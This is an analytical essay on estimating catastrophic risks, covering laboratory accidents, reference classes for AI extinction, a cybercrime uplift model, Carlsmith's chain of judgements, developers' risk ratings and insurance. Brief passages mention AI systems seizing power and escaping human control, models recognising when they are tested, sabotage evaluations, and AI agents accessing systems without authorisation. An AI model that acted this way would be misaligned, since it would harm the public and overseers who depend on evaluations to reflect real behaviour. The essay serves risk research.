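The National Institutes of Health hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to estimate the absolute risk of an accident. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain why their firm could supply only relative risks. The United States kept no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and didn't know how many high-containment laboratories it had. Human error was the main source of risk. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the associated fan was to fail. Yet the firm found only one source of error rates from biological laboratories, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. It borrowed the other rates, mainly from aerospace and nuclear power.

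A relative risk can be right even when the borrowed rate behind it is wrong, for the same reason that the Reactor Safety Study ranked accidents better than it estimated their risk. Absolute figures circulated anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* attributes to the Gryphon report a yearly chance of 0.002 to 0.1 percent that American research of this kind causes a pandemic by accident. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research is American, which gives a worldwide range of 0.016 to 0.8 percent. The top of the range is 50 times the bottom both before and after these adjustments, because they are treated as exact. The final range is therefore too narrow even if the original one was right.

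It is also unclear whether old accident records overstate or understate today's risk. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* notes that safety equipment has improved over the decades, but that new laboratories have opened under other regulators.

### Reference classes for extinction caused by AI

The virologists had data on accidents in laboratories like the ones in question, but the nearest comparisons for AI that generally surpasses people are much less similar. In 2023 a researcher collected many of these comparisons in an informal exercise and calculated what each would imply for the chance that such AI causes human extinction by 2070. The resulting figures are priors, or starting estimates made before considering any evidence about AI in particular.

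| Reference class | What it counts | Lowest to highest value | Weighted average | Weighted geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Other species that died out, such as large mammals after humans arrived | 0 to 67 percent | 6.7 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinctions so far (none) | 0.6 to 6.3 percent | 3.9 percent | 2.8 percent |
| Product defects | Recalled cars and meat, withdrawn drugs | near 0 to 58.5 percent | 2.3 percent | 0.06 percent |
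| Existing AI systems | Serious incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.10 percent | 0.07 percent | 0.14 percent |
| Other alleged extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovae, biological attacks | 0 to 0.056 percent | 0.005 percent | 0.0004 percent |

The researcher intuitively gave less weight to classes that seemed less relevant, and replaced values of exactly 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value. Different ways of combining the classes gave priors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 percent. The table contains at least one mistake, because the geometric average for existing AI systems is higher than any of the values averaged, which is impossible.

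Changing the comparison class from hazards such as asteroids to newly capable species raises the average risk more than a thousandfold. Refining a class can have a much smaller effect. A reader suggested that the best comparison for people facing AI was other human species facing *Homo sapiens*. The researcher roughly estimated that perhaps one in 18 of those species (5.6 percent) died out because of us, which is close to the figure for species in general.

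The class of threatening inventions shows how much can depend on the method when the count is zero. The researcher used a standard formula for such cases:

estimate = (extinctions + 0.5) / (inventions + 1)

The formula gives 0.6 percent for no extinctions among 81 single inventions and 6.3 percent for none among seven broad categories, which matches the range in the table. The history is the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes from how inventions are grouped, such as whether all nuclear technology counts once or several times. The 0.5 is part of the formula and doesn't represent any event. The rule that gave the eleventh software project a one in 12 chance of falling short would use 1 instead of 0.5 and add 2 to the number of inventions, which would nearly double both answers.

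The type of average matters too. If newly capable species, at 6.7 percent, and asteroids and similar threats, at 0.005 percent, get equal weight, the ordinary average is about 3.4 percent and the geometric average is 0.2 percent. The ordinary average is correct if the weights stand for the chance that each class is the right guide, because it follows from the rules of probability. It stays high unless the species class gets very little weight. Someone who accepts 6.7 percent for that class and wants an overall figure of 1 in 10,000 must give it a weight below 0.15 percent. A figure of 1 in 6 is higher than the average of any class, so reaching it requires relying on one of the highest comparisons within a class, such as the large mammals.

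The same exercise estimated how much of humanity's current resources AI would control, and got 5 to 60 percent, with averages of 16 to 26 percent. The classes included the share of land that humans use, the share of the economy that governments spend, the share of major inventions that transformed society, and the share of work tasks that AI could automate. A share can't exceed 100 percent, and people pick comparisons like government spending because they are large, so a range of only twelvefold doesn't mean that anyone knows the answer better. The researcher also stressed that AI could control resources on people's behalf, so 60 percent wouldn't necessarily mean that people had lost control.

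### The argument against using such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject the whole approach. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by counting past cases in a reference class, deducing it from a trusted model, or relying on personal judgement. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and the physics connects those to large ones. Forecasters of AI risk have only personal judgement, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

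They concede that no event has a single correct reference class and that similarity is a matter of degree. Estimates for car accidents might vary by 20 percent depending on the data chosen, which an insurer can tolerate. But they argue that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents contain no information about the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The thousandfold gap between classes in the 2023 exercise supports their argument, since one would expect the classes to agree more closely if they were all rough guides to the same quantity.

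They also reject a track record as a substitute, because even a very long one might not expose a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is just as good except that he never gives a probability below 1 percent. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the perfect forecaster would get the better Brier score. The number is so large because they assume that the questions cover all probabilities evenly and that the two forecasters answer different questions. A test designed to detect exaggeration of rare risks could be much shorter. If a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, but there would be only a 5 percent chance of that if the forecasts were right. Such a test would still not show whether the forecaster's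 skill carries over to AI, so their objection stands on that point.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the scoring rules push forecasts up, because the penalty under a logarithmic score is unlimited when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that happens. More precisely, they say in a footnote, an unsure forecaster does best to report the mean of her range, which may be well above its median. But the mean is the right figure for deciding how much to spend on precautions.

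### Replies to the argument

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, made much the same point as Karger, that people forecast whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast themselves when they call policies that restrict AI development unnecessary. Words like "negligible" mean different things to different readers, and a number can be compared with later numbers. The product manager cites Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, while newspapers disagreed about what would happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. Wars have many precedents, though, so this success alone doesn't show that forecasts about AI would be reliable.

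In another of the reply's examples, a person puts the risk from AI at one in a million but sees a 1 percent chance of a cyberattack that would raise her estimate to one in 1,000. These beliefs contradict each other, because a 1 percent chance of arriving at one in 1,000 implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times her stated figure of one in a million. If she had said only that the risk was tiny and that an attack would worry her, nobody could have caught the mistake. But removing contradictions doesn't show which of the consistent views is true. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting as a way to think but object to governments using the results to justify costly restrictions.

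A reader commenting under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay identifies its weak point. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low either, or that restricting AI would be "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), as the essay asserts. Narayanan and Kapoor examine reasons forecasts might be too high and set aside reasons they might be too low. They defend this by saying the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of the numbers. Someone who thinks a company should show its product is safe before releasing it could accept everything they say about reference classes and still put the burden on the developers.

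The comment also questions their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, since by the same logic policies should also hold up if the risk is high. Another reader raises a difficulty that affects every figure in the debate. An asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth can be stated for a world in which nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what its owner wants is part of making a product that sells. A forecaster who expects people to prevent a disaster may therefore give a lower figure than one who assumes they won't try.

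### Whether a thousandfold range is an honest answer

Narayanan and Kapoor show that nobody should defend a policy by citing a single probability as if it were known, but they don't show that the risk is small. Their critics show that numbers make beliefs easier to check, and that doubt about the numbers doesn't favour inaction. However, the critics don't supply a reference class for deciding which number to use.

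The range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 does better than either laboratory estimate on the test for inherited false precision, because its width comes from disagreement among the comparisons. It shows how far a person's starting point can move with the choice of reference class. It isn't a predictive interval, since nobody has said how likely the truth is to lie inside it, and some of the values used to produce it lie outside it. The averages of 0.03 to 4 percent are more likely to mislead, because they depend on intuitive weights and anyone who quotes 4 percent alone leaves out the most informative part of the result.

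Even a range this wide can settle some decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and that a government thinks it worth the cost if it lowers the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. The measure is then worthwhile if the risk is above 1 in 10,000. The whole range lies above that, so anyone whose estimate falls within it should support the measure. Suppose a more expensive measure also removes a tenth of the risk, but has to lower it by at least 1 in 1,000 to be worth the cost. That measure is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1 percent. The range extends far above and below 1 percent, so the government would have to decide on other grounds or find better evidence.

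## Frontier AI risk estimates traced to their inputs

A government will learn little from records of asteroid impacts and extinct species about whether the risk from AI is above or below 1 percent. Researchers and developers have also published estimates based on what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm. Some multiply a past rate of harm by the increase expected from AI, while others use broad bands, a chain of judged probabilities, or a word such as "low". Tracing each estimate back to its inputs shows which parts come from records and which are somebody's judgment.

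### From crime records to a yearly loss

The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes a six-step method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

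The analysts first choose the scenarios and break each one into factors:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. Next, they pick tests of AI ability and ask experts how a given result would change each factor. Finally, they combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from each factor's range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many thousands of times.

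One of the nine models covers criminal groups of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through unpatched software that faces the internet, steal the company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The table shows the inputs for a world without useful AI:

| Factor | Most likely value (90 percent range) | From records | From judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
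| Groups | 10 (1 to 40) | Size of one large ransomware operation, surveys of victims | Total number of attackers, share in ten-person groups |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75 to 500) | Victims per attacker | Working time per attack, choice between three calculations |
| Chance of success | 6.4 percent | Surveys of company defences | Nearly every step in the attack |
| Damage per success | about $0.8 million | Surveys of ransoms and recovery costs | Conversion from typical to average ransom |

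Multiplying the most likely values gives a loss of about $102 million a year.

The estimate of ten groups starts from the number of affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by a larger operation. One operation, LockBit, had 193 affiliates at its peak. Murray and colleagues assumed that three big operations have 150 each and five smaller ones have 50 each, 700 in total. They then assumed that 200 of these are ten-person groups, that 40 percent of those pursue companies of the right size, that 40 percent of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of the rest break in through software flaws. That leaves nine or ten groups.

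The share that both steal and encrypt is the easiest of these percentages to dispute. Other sources that Murray and colleagues cite found data theft in 83 to 96 percent of ransomware cases, although some of those attackers may have skipped encryption. If the share were 90 percent instead of 40, there would be about 21 groups, and the estimated loss would more than double.

The number of attempts depends on the unit of measurement, as the laboratory accident rates did. Records suggest three to six successful attacks per affiliate per year. Murray and colleagues treat an affiliate as a whole group in one place, but in another they apply a rate of three or four successes to each of its ten members. A group could therefore have anywhere from three to about 35 successes a year. The values they chose, 200 attempts with a 6.4 percent chance of success, imply about 13, which is a reasonable compromise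 but not one that the records alone determine.

The 6.4 percent figure comes from multiplying the success rates of nine steps, such as getting in, running hostile code and reaching the backups. Few of these rates have been measured. For running hostile code, Murray and colleagues considered how many companies have antivirus software and staff to respond to its alerts, then estimated a 50 percent chance of success, with a range from 20 to 90 percent.

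The modellers could check one part of the result, the ransoms, against an outcome. The model implies that these groups collect roughly $20 million a year in ransoms. If every ransomware attacker earned as much per person, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to one company's estimate of $813 million for 2024. Ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled loss, though, and the check depends on the same assumed number of attackers.

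### What AI adds to the baseline

To estimate uplift, Murray and colleagues used two sets of test problems, Cybench (40 puzzles from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). In October 2025 they put the best available results at 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. For each factor, experts considered an AI that could solve a particular problem and all easier ones, and estimated what the factor would become if attackers had unrestricted use of that AI.

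This is a second transfer, from test problems to crime. It is fairly direct for breaking in, since BountyBench involves exploiting flaws in real software. It is much less direct for persuading a victim to pay, which Murray and colleagues linked to Cybench because they had no better benchmark. Their experts disagreed about whether an AI that is good at code would also be good at negotiating.

They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts estimated uplift for the ransomware model only, because each had to supply dozens of estimates with ranges and reasons. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary specialists, and one human expert looked for implausible values. They ran the simulated specialists on the ransomware model too, with these results:

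| Ability of the attackers' AI | 5th percentile | Most likely loss | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Solves every problem in both sets | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $1 million difference between the first row and the baseline of $102 million does not measure how much risk AI adds, because the two figures come from different calculations. The baseline is the product of the most likely values, while the table shows the most likely result of a simulation. For the AI of October 2025, the most likely values of the nine steps multiply to a success rate of about 11 percent, but the simulation's most likely success rate is 1.6 percent. When several uncertain probabilities are multiplied, one low value is enough to make the product low, so the results cluster at low values, with a long tail of higher ones.

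In the first row, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, while moving to an AI that solves every problem only doubles the most likely loss. That doubling could still be more reliable than either dollar figure, because an error in the number of criminal groups would affect both rows in the same way.

The human experts expected much more uplift in this scenario, in some cases more than ten times as much. Their estimates also had such a long upper tail that the average loss was above the middle half of the results. The simulated specialists' probabilities differed from the experts' by less than 6 percent on average, but their values for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower.

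The simulated specialists' narrow ranges also distorted some results. In two of the nine risk models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to *reduce* the expected loss. This was partly because the language model's estimates reflected the possibility that unreliable tools might hinder skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. Much of an expected loss comes from the upper tail, so cutting off the tail lowers the average even if the median stays the same.

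The simulated ransomware range does fairly well on the test for inherited false precision, because it is wide and includes doubt about how far crime records and test scores apply to attackers with AI. The $102 million figure would fail the test if someone quoted it without a range. The ranges for the other eight models are probably too narrow. Murray and colleagues compared the simulated specialists with people only on ransomware, then relied on them for subjects such as sabotage of power plants and espionage by states. The ranges leave out the possibility that the language model is worse at those subjects. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions.

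### Conditional forecasts of epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute applied the idea of a baseline and an uplift to biology, using human judgment to estimate both. It asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent. Assuming AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, their median rose to 1.5 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent assuming that governments and companies also screened orders for synthetic DNA and protected AI models better against misuse.

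We can't tell from history which of these figures is closest. Even if nobody had caused such an epidemic in the past 50 years, the zero-event formula would rule out only rates above 6 percent a year, which is four times the highest figure. The fivefold increase is also a judgement, because nobody has measured how often AI turns a failed attempt into an epidemic.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but a written test in 2025 suggested that one of OpenAI's models already had. Participants who learn that the condition was met years early may also change their minds about what it implies, so the risk is not necessarily 1.5 percent now. They might decide, for instance, that answering questions about laboratory problems is easier than they thought and less closely related to making a virus.

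Basing the estimate on a condition closer to the harm would help. As Murray and colleagues describe, Righetti and Halstead estimated how much more likely a lone terrorist would be to start an epidemic if AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. Researchers could in principle estimate the increase in that share with a controlled trial on a harmless substitute. They would still have to judge how many people with this ability would attempt an attack and how far the virus would spread.

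### Bands instead of point estimates

In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI without asking for exact probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, summarises the procedure. An assessor lists what a system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. She traces paths forward from these traits to possible harms, and backward from each harm to the traits it would require. She records her assumptions and places each risk in a band.

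The bands cover severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood, in steps that span orders of magnitude. For the likelihood, the assessor multiplies three judgements:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

Unlike the Reactor Safety Study, this method doesn't start from borrowed failure rates, and a band makes it plain that the answer is rough.

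A band can still be too narrow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she places each of the three probabilities between 10 and 100 percent, a single tenfold band. The product could then be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 percent. If the three errors are independent and every value is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90 percent of results spans a factor of about 46, so reporting one tenfold band for the product would understate her uncertainty. Bands can also misrepresent changes of opinion. If one band ends at 1 percent and the next runs from 1 to 10 percent, revising an estimate from 0.9 to 1.1 percent changes its band, but revising it from 1.1 to 9 percent does not.

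### Carlsmith's six judgements

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith borrowed no rate at all. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, he broke the danger from AI that pursues power into six claims about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Claim, in brief | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to make AI that plans well and understands power | 65 percent | 65 percent |
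| They have good reason to make and use it | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| A safe version is far harder to make than a dangerous but tempting one | 40 percent | 21 percent |
| Some of these systems grab power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 14 percent |
| People lose control for good | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
| The loss of control amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

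Carlsmith presented the numbers as rough and subjective and rounded the result to 5 percent. In 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 percent.

The estimate uses no borrowed rate, so it has no false precision from that source, but it is still less exact than "5 percent" suggests. If all six probabilities were ten percentage points lower, the product would be 1.6 percent. If the first five were ten points higher and the last were 100 percent, it would be about 13 percent. Few people could say whether their confidence in such a claim is 40 or 50 percent, yet doubt of that size at each step is enough to make the highest total about eight times the lowest.

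These errors may not cancel. Someone who is too optimistic about how carefully companies behave will probably set several of the six probabilities too low. A late step is also hard to judge because the forecaster has to imagine a world in which all the earlier claims turned out to be true. In that world, AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, which is some evidence that people can't control it well. A forecaster who forgets this will underestimate the fifth probability. But damage on that scale might also frighten governments into acting, which would lower that probability.

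The chain helps locate disagreements. Two people whose totals are 1 and 20 percent can compare their six answers and find, for example, that they differ mostly over how hard it is to make a safe version. They still have no track record to settle that difference. The chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, so a person who accepts every number should add some probability for the other routes.

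### Developers' ratings in words

Developers mostly rate these risks in words. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, and they add protections when tests show that a model has passed one. Jackson and colleagues note that most of these thresholds are qualitative. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" for makers of biological weapons identifies the right concern, but two companies could apply it quite differently.

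Anthropic's risk reports also assess the overall risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They have described the risk of a resulting catastrophe in terms such as very low but not negligible. The evidence includes tests for hidden goals, tests of whether a model can sabotage work unnoticed, and monitoring of the model's behavior inside the company.

Such a rating can't be falsely precise, but it is hard to use. A company can keep the same phrase for a new model even if its staff think the risk has tripled, and nobody outside the company could tell.

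A number would make the limits of the evidence behind the words easier to see. Suppose a developer tests a model on 3,000 tasks where it could misbehave, and it never does. By the zero-event formula, this excludes only rates above one in 1,000 per task. If customers then give the model a million similar tasks a day, the test result would be consistent with up to 1,000 cases of misbehavior a day. Most would do little harm, so the developer also needs evidence on how often misbehavior leads to a disaster.

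The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. Workshop participants worried that models can recognise when they are being tested. Applying the test results to ordinary use therefore adds uncertainty, even though the data come from the same system. A verdict of "low" might be right, but supporting it takes both the test results and a judgement about how well they carry over to ordinary use.

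### How a worked example became an input

A figure based on judgement can begin to look more exact when other people build on it. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a worked example in which three companies race to build very advanced AI. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the group judges the chance of catastrophe to be 75 percent. It judges that the chance would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

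In late 2026 an economist used them to fit a model of the race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, first converts the probability of catastrophe *P* into a cumulative hazard *H*:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*), so *P* = 0.75 gives *H* = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

Gan then solves for the values that make the model reproduce both percentages. One of these values, the monthly rate at which safety research adds to knowledge, is 0.086116. The six decimal places let other economists repeat the calculation, but they contain no more information about AI than the round numbers Gan started from.

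The model's results also look more exact than its inputs. In the model, if all three companies followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75 to 4.1 percent. A reader who saw "4.1 percent" in a news story might well mistake it for a finding about AI rather than a result of the model's inputs.

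Gan warns against this, writing that the inputs describe a scenario and "are not estimates", and reruns the model with 25 percent in place of 75, which changes some conclusions considerably. In the model, racing companies face a higher risk than coordinated ones, both because each wants to win and because each bears only some of the danger it creates. The desire to win explains 65 percent of the gap on average when the input is 75 percent, and 44 percent when it is 25. With an input below about 11.8 percent, the model can no longer reproduce the racing speed it assumes. Carlsmith's original 5 percent is lower than that, although he was answering a different question.

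Other conclusions depend less on the 75 percent risk figure. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company still gains as much as before from going faster. This argument assumes that the companies want to win, but it doesn't rely on the risk figure.

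The 75 percent is not based on any record, unlike the mortgage ratings, which at least started from real default rates. The extra digits come from the calculation. An economist can prevent the misunderstanding by running the model on a wide range of inputs, as Gan partly does, and rounding the results.

### What a limit on risk would require

A legal cap like the one in the AI Futures Project's example would need much better estimates than these. A company could show that it complies only if its whole range lay below the cap, and the government could prove a breach only if the whole range lay above it. The range for simulated losses from ransomware with the AI of October 2025 runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. If the cap fell between those figures, the outcome would depend on whose judgement counted under the law.

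The same difficulty arises for extinction caused by AI. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 1 percent and the AI experts' median was above it, so a company facing a 1 percent cap would have reason to hire assessors who think like superforecasters.

Risk models are also incomplete, because nobody can model every way to misuse AI. Participants in the workshop thought that many current methods therefore give something like a lower bound on risk. Such a bound, if sound, can show that a company exceeds a cap but not that it stays under one.

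Murray and colleagues point to aviation as a field with a concrete limit, the airliner standard of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No practical test can confirm a rate that low, but aircraft makers can draw on long records for similar parts and materials, which AI developers lack.

How much risk the limit allows also depends on how exposure is measured. Flight hours are a natural measure for aircraft, but AI has no obvious equivalent. Suppose a developer runs a million copies of a model around the clock. Together they accumulate almost 9 billion hours a year, so a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would permit about nine catastrophes a year, which is far too lax. If the regulator counted all the copies as one system, the limit would permit one catastrophe every 114,000 years, which would be impossible to verify. The rule was also written for the loss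 of a single aircraft, with at most a few hundred people on board. For an accident that could kill millions, a regulator would have to base the limit on the harm the accident could cause.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a company choosing between two protections may only need to know which removes more risk. Two models can give different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the protections in the same order. Similarly, the Reactor Safety Study ranked accidents better than it estimated their frequency.

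### The case for explicit numbers

The modellers know their figures are uncertain, and their main argument for publishing them is that others can correct a number. Hardly any outcome would disprove a company's prediction that AI will increase cybercrime "significantly", but if the company predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses stay flat, somebody can look for the mistake in the model.

The ransomware model supports this argument. Because Murray and colleagues published each step, a reader can change the share of groups that both steal and encrypt data from 40 percent to 90 percent, or notice that "affiliate" sometimes means a person and sometimes a group. A reader could do neither with a rating of "low". The Lewis review could criticise the square root in the Reactor Safety Study because that study also showed its calculation.

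Correction works best when outcomes are eventually observed, but a catastrophe may never occur. Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray, list this among the main open problems. Nobody can validate a model without comparing it with outcomes, and these models are meant to prevent those outcomes. Even ordinary cybercrime is hard to use as a check, because victims hide attacks and sources disagree about the damage.

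Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, which can be a serious mistake. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the chance of success at each step with AI help is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent. If the five chances are independent, the average chance that the whole attack succeeds is about 3 percent. If they are always the same, because an AI that is good at one step is good at all of them, it is about 16 percent. But estimating every relationship soon becomes impractical, since five inputs have ten pairs that might be related and ten inputs have 45. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by linking the steps to test scores and by drawing all the values in each simulation run from one expert, but they don't estimate the remaining relationships.

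A more detailed model isn't always better either. When data are poor, it may give "a false sense of accuracy", according to the workshop report, since every added step needs another number that somebody has to guess. Simpler models are easier to check, and comparing several different ones can show how much the result depends on how the analyst set up the problem. Agreement between them is reassuring only if they don't share the same guesses.

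Language models used as experts are cheap and can answer thousands of questions, but they are products of the technology whose risk they are estimating and may share its blind spots. Some participants objected to using them, citing a lack of evidence that they work. Others pointed out that few people know both AI and the relevant field well, so without the models there may be no estimate.

The baseline method also becomes less reliable over time. In the ransomware model, defenders don't respond to AI, but in reality attackers and defenders both keep changing their methods. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, researchers will also find it harder to observe what attacks look like without it. Older records will be out of date, and researchers won't know how much AI contributed to the attacks in newer ones.

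Controlled trials could replace some of the lost baseline. Researchers would give an AI model to one group of volunteers but not another, and compare how often each group completes a step of an attack in a safe environment. The workshop report recommends comparing the results with a risk model's predictions before using them as inputs to that model. In the ransomware risk model, the AI of October 2025 raises the most likely value for the chance of breaking in from 60 to 66 percent. Researchers would need about 1,000 attempts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small, and the trial would test only one of the nine steps.

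## Incident records and insurance for AI without a loss history

AI already has a record of small losses. Chatbots have given customers false information, and fraudsters have used fake video to steal money. Several organisations keep lists of such incidents. If large losses arise in the same way as small ones, only less often, an analyst could extrapolate from these lists to unprecedented catastrophes. Insurers' behaviour may also provide evidence, since insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk.

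### Incident counts without exposure

In 2026 Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, compared four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports that the number of cases grew by 29.7 to 62.2 percent a year, depending on the database. Over five years, the lower rate would multiply the number of cases by 3.7 and the higher rate by 11. Eling warns that the growth rates also reflect reporting habits, wider use of AI and changes in what the databases cover, so they are not actuarial loss estimates.

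An analyst can't turn these incident counts into rates, because nobody records how often people use AI. If use doubled in a year while reports rose by 60 percent, reports per use would have fallen by a fifth.

Comparisons within a database have the same weakness. In the OECD's incident data, physical harm is more than twice as common for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. Oversight may well prevent injuries, but the same pattern would appear if journalists wrote about unsupervised systems only when they injured someone.

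Lawsuit counts are also hard to interpret. CSIS cites a nearly elevenfold rise in American lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025. The figure comes from Testudo, which sells AI insurance, and the comparison starts in a year when few people had used the technology.

On several occasions in 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, accessed external computer systems without authorisation. Records of such incidents can help analysts estimate how often safeguards fail, much as records of stuck valves helped in reactor risk studies. But the AI incident records contain little information about how much damage a failure could do.

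### Extending the curve from small losses to large ones

The known losses vary enormously in size. CSIS lists 812 Canadian dollars for a false promise by Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million for a deepfake fraud at the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. One common way to describe such a spread is a power law:

P(loss above *x*) = (*x*/*x*₀)^(−*a*)

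Here *x*₀ is the smallest loss included, and *a* determines how quickly larger losses become rare. If *a* is 1, losses above ten times a given size are one tenth as common as losses above that size.

Suppose an analyst has data on losses above $10 million and wants to know what share of them will exceed $100 billion, which is 10,000 times as large. If *a* is 0.7, the share is about 1 in 630. If *a* is 1.5, it is 1 in a million. With 20 losses above $10 million a year, the analyst would expect a $100 billion loss about every 32 years in the first case and every 50,000 years in the second.

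More data would narrow this range only slowly. The standard error of *a* is roughly *a*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of losses above *x*₀. With 25 losses and a best estimate of 1, the 95 percent interval for *a* runs from about 0.6 to 1.4, which puts the share between 1 in 250 and 1 in 400,000. The analyst would need about 250 losses above $10 million to narrow the share to a tenfold range. These intervals account only for sampling error and assume that the curve keeps its shape up to $100 billion.

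That assumption is hard to defend for AI. CSIS attributes all four of its examples to systems that confidently generate false content, but by its own description one was a fraud that used a fake video and another was a copyright settlement. A curve fitted to them would combine losses with different causes, and the mix of causes may change.

### When a new mechanism breaks the curve

Each loss on CSIS's list fell on a single organisation. Thousands of companies now depend on the same few models, so one flaw could harm many of them at once. If a flaw cost 10,000 companies $1 million each, the total would be $10 billion, but each company's loss would be too small to appear in data that start at $10 million. Even a perfectly accurate curve for individual losses could therefore leave out the risk of many companies losing money at once.

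An analyst can't solve the problem by choosing a different value for *a*. The new mechanism needs a term of its own:

yearly rate of losses above *x* = *m*(*x*/*x*₀)^(−*a*) + *r*

where *m* is the yearly number of losses above *x*₀ and *r* is the rate at which the new mechanism causes losses above *x*. The incident records contain information only about the first term. With 20 losses a year and *a* at 1.5, that term gives one $100 billion loss in 50,000 years. If *r* is one in 1,000 years, it accounts for 98 percent of the total, and no amount of incident data would reveal it.

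Incident records contain no smaller versions of some of the harms people fear most. An incident in which a chatbot invents a discount is almost no help in estimating the chance that AI helps someone start an epidemic, or that people lose control of an AI system. The 2023 exercise on reference classes extrapolated from AI incidents to extinction, so its result left out any mechanism that hadn't yet caused an incident.

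A straight extrapolation of the curve can also overestimate the risk because it leaves out two things. Companies repair faults after small losses, and some kinds of loss have a natural ceiling, such as the balance of the account a fraudster empties.

### How insurers handled reactors and terrorism

The nuclear insurance pools of the 1950s offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, but a serious accident could cost far more. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress required operators of large reactors to buy the private cover available, added $500 million of government protection and limited total liability to the sum of the two. Congress has repeatedly renewed the act, most recently until 2065.

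Private insurance pools did sell nuclear cover for the first $60 million of damage, so CSIS goes too far in saying that private insurers had made clear they would not insure nuclear power at any price the utilities could pay. We can't infer from the pools' premiums how likely insurers thought a $500 million accident was, because they would pay the same for that as for a $60 million one.

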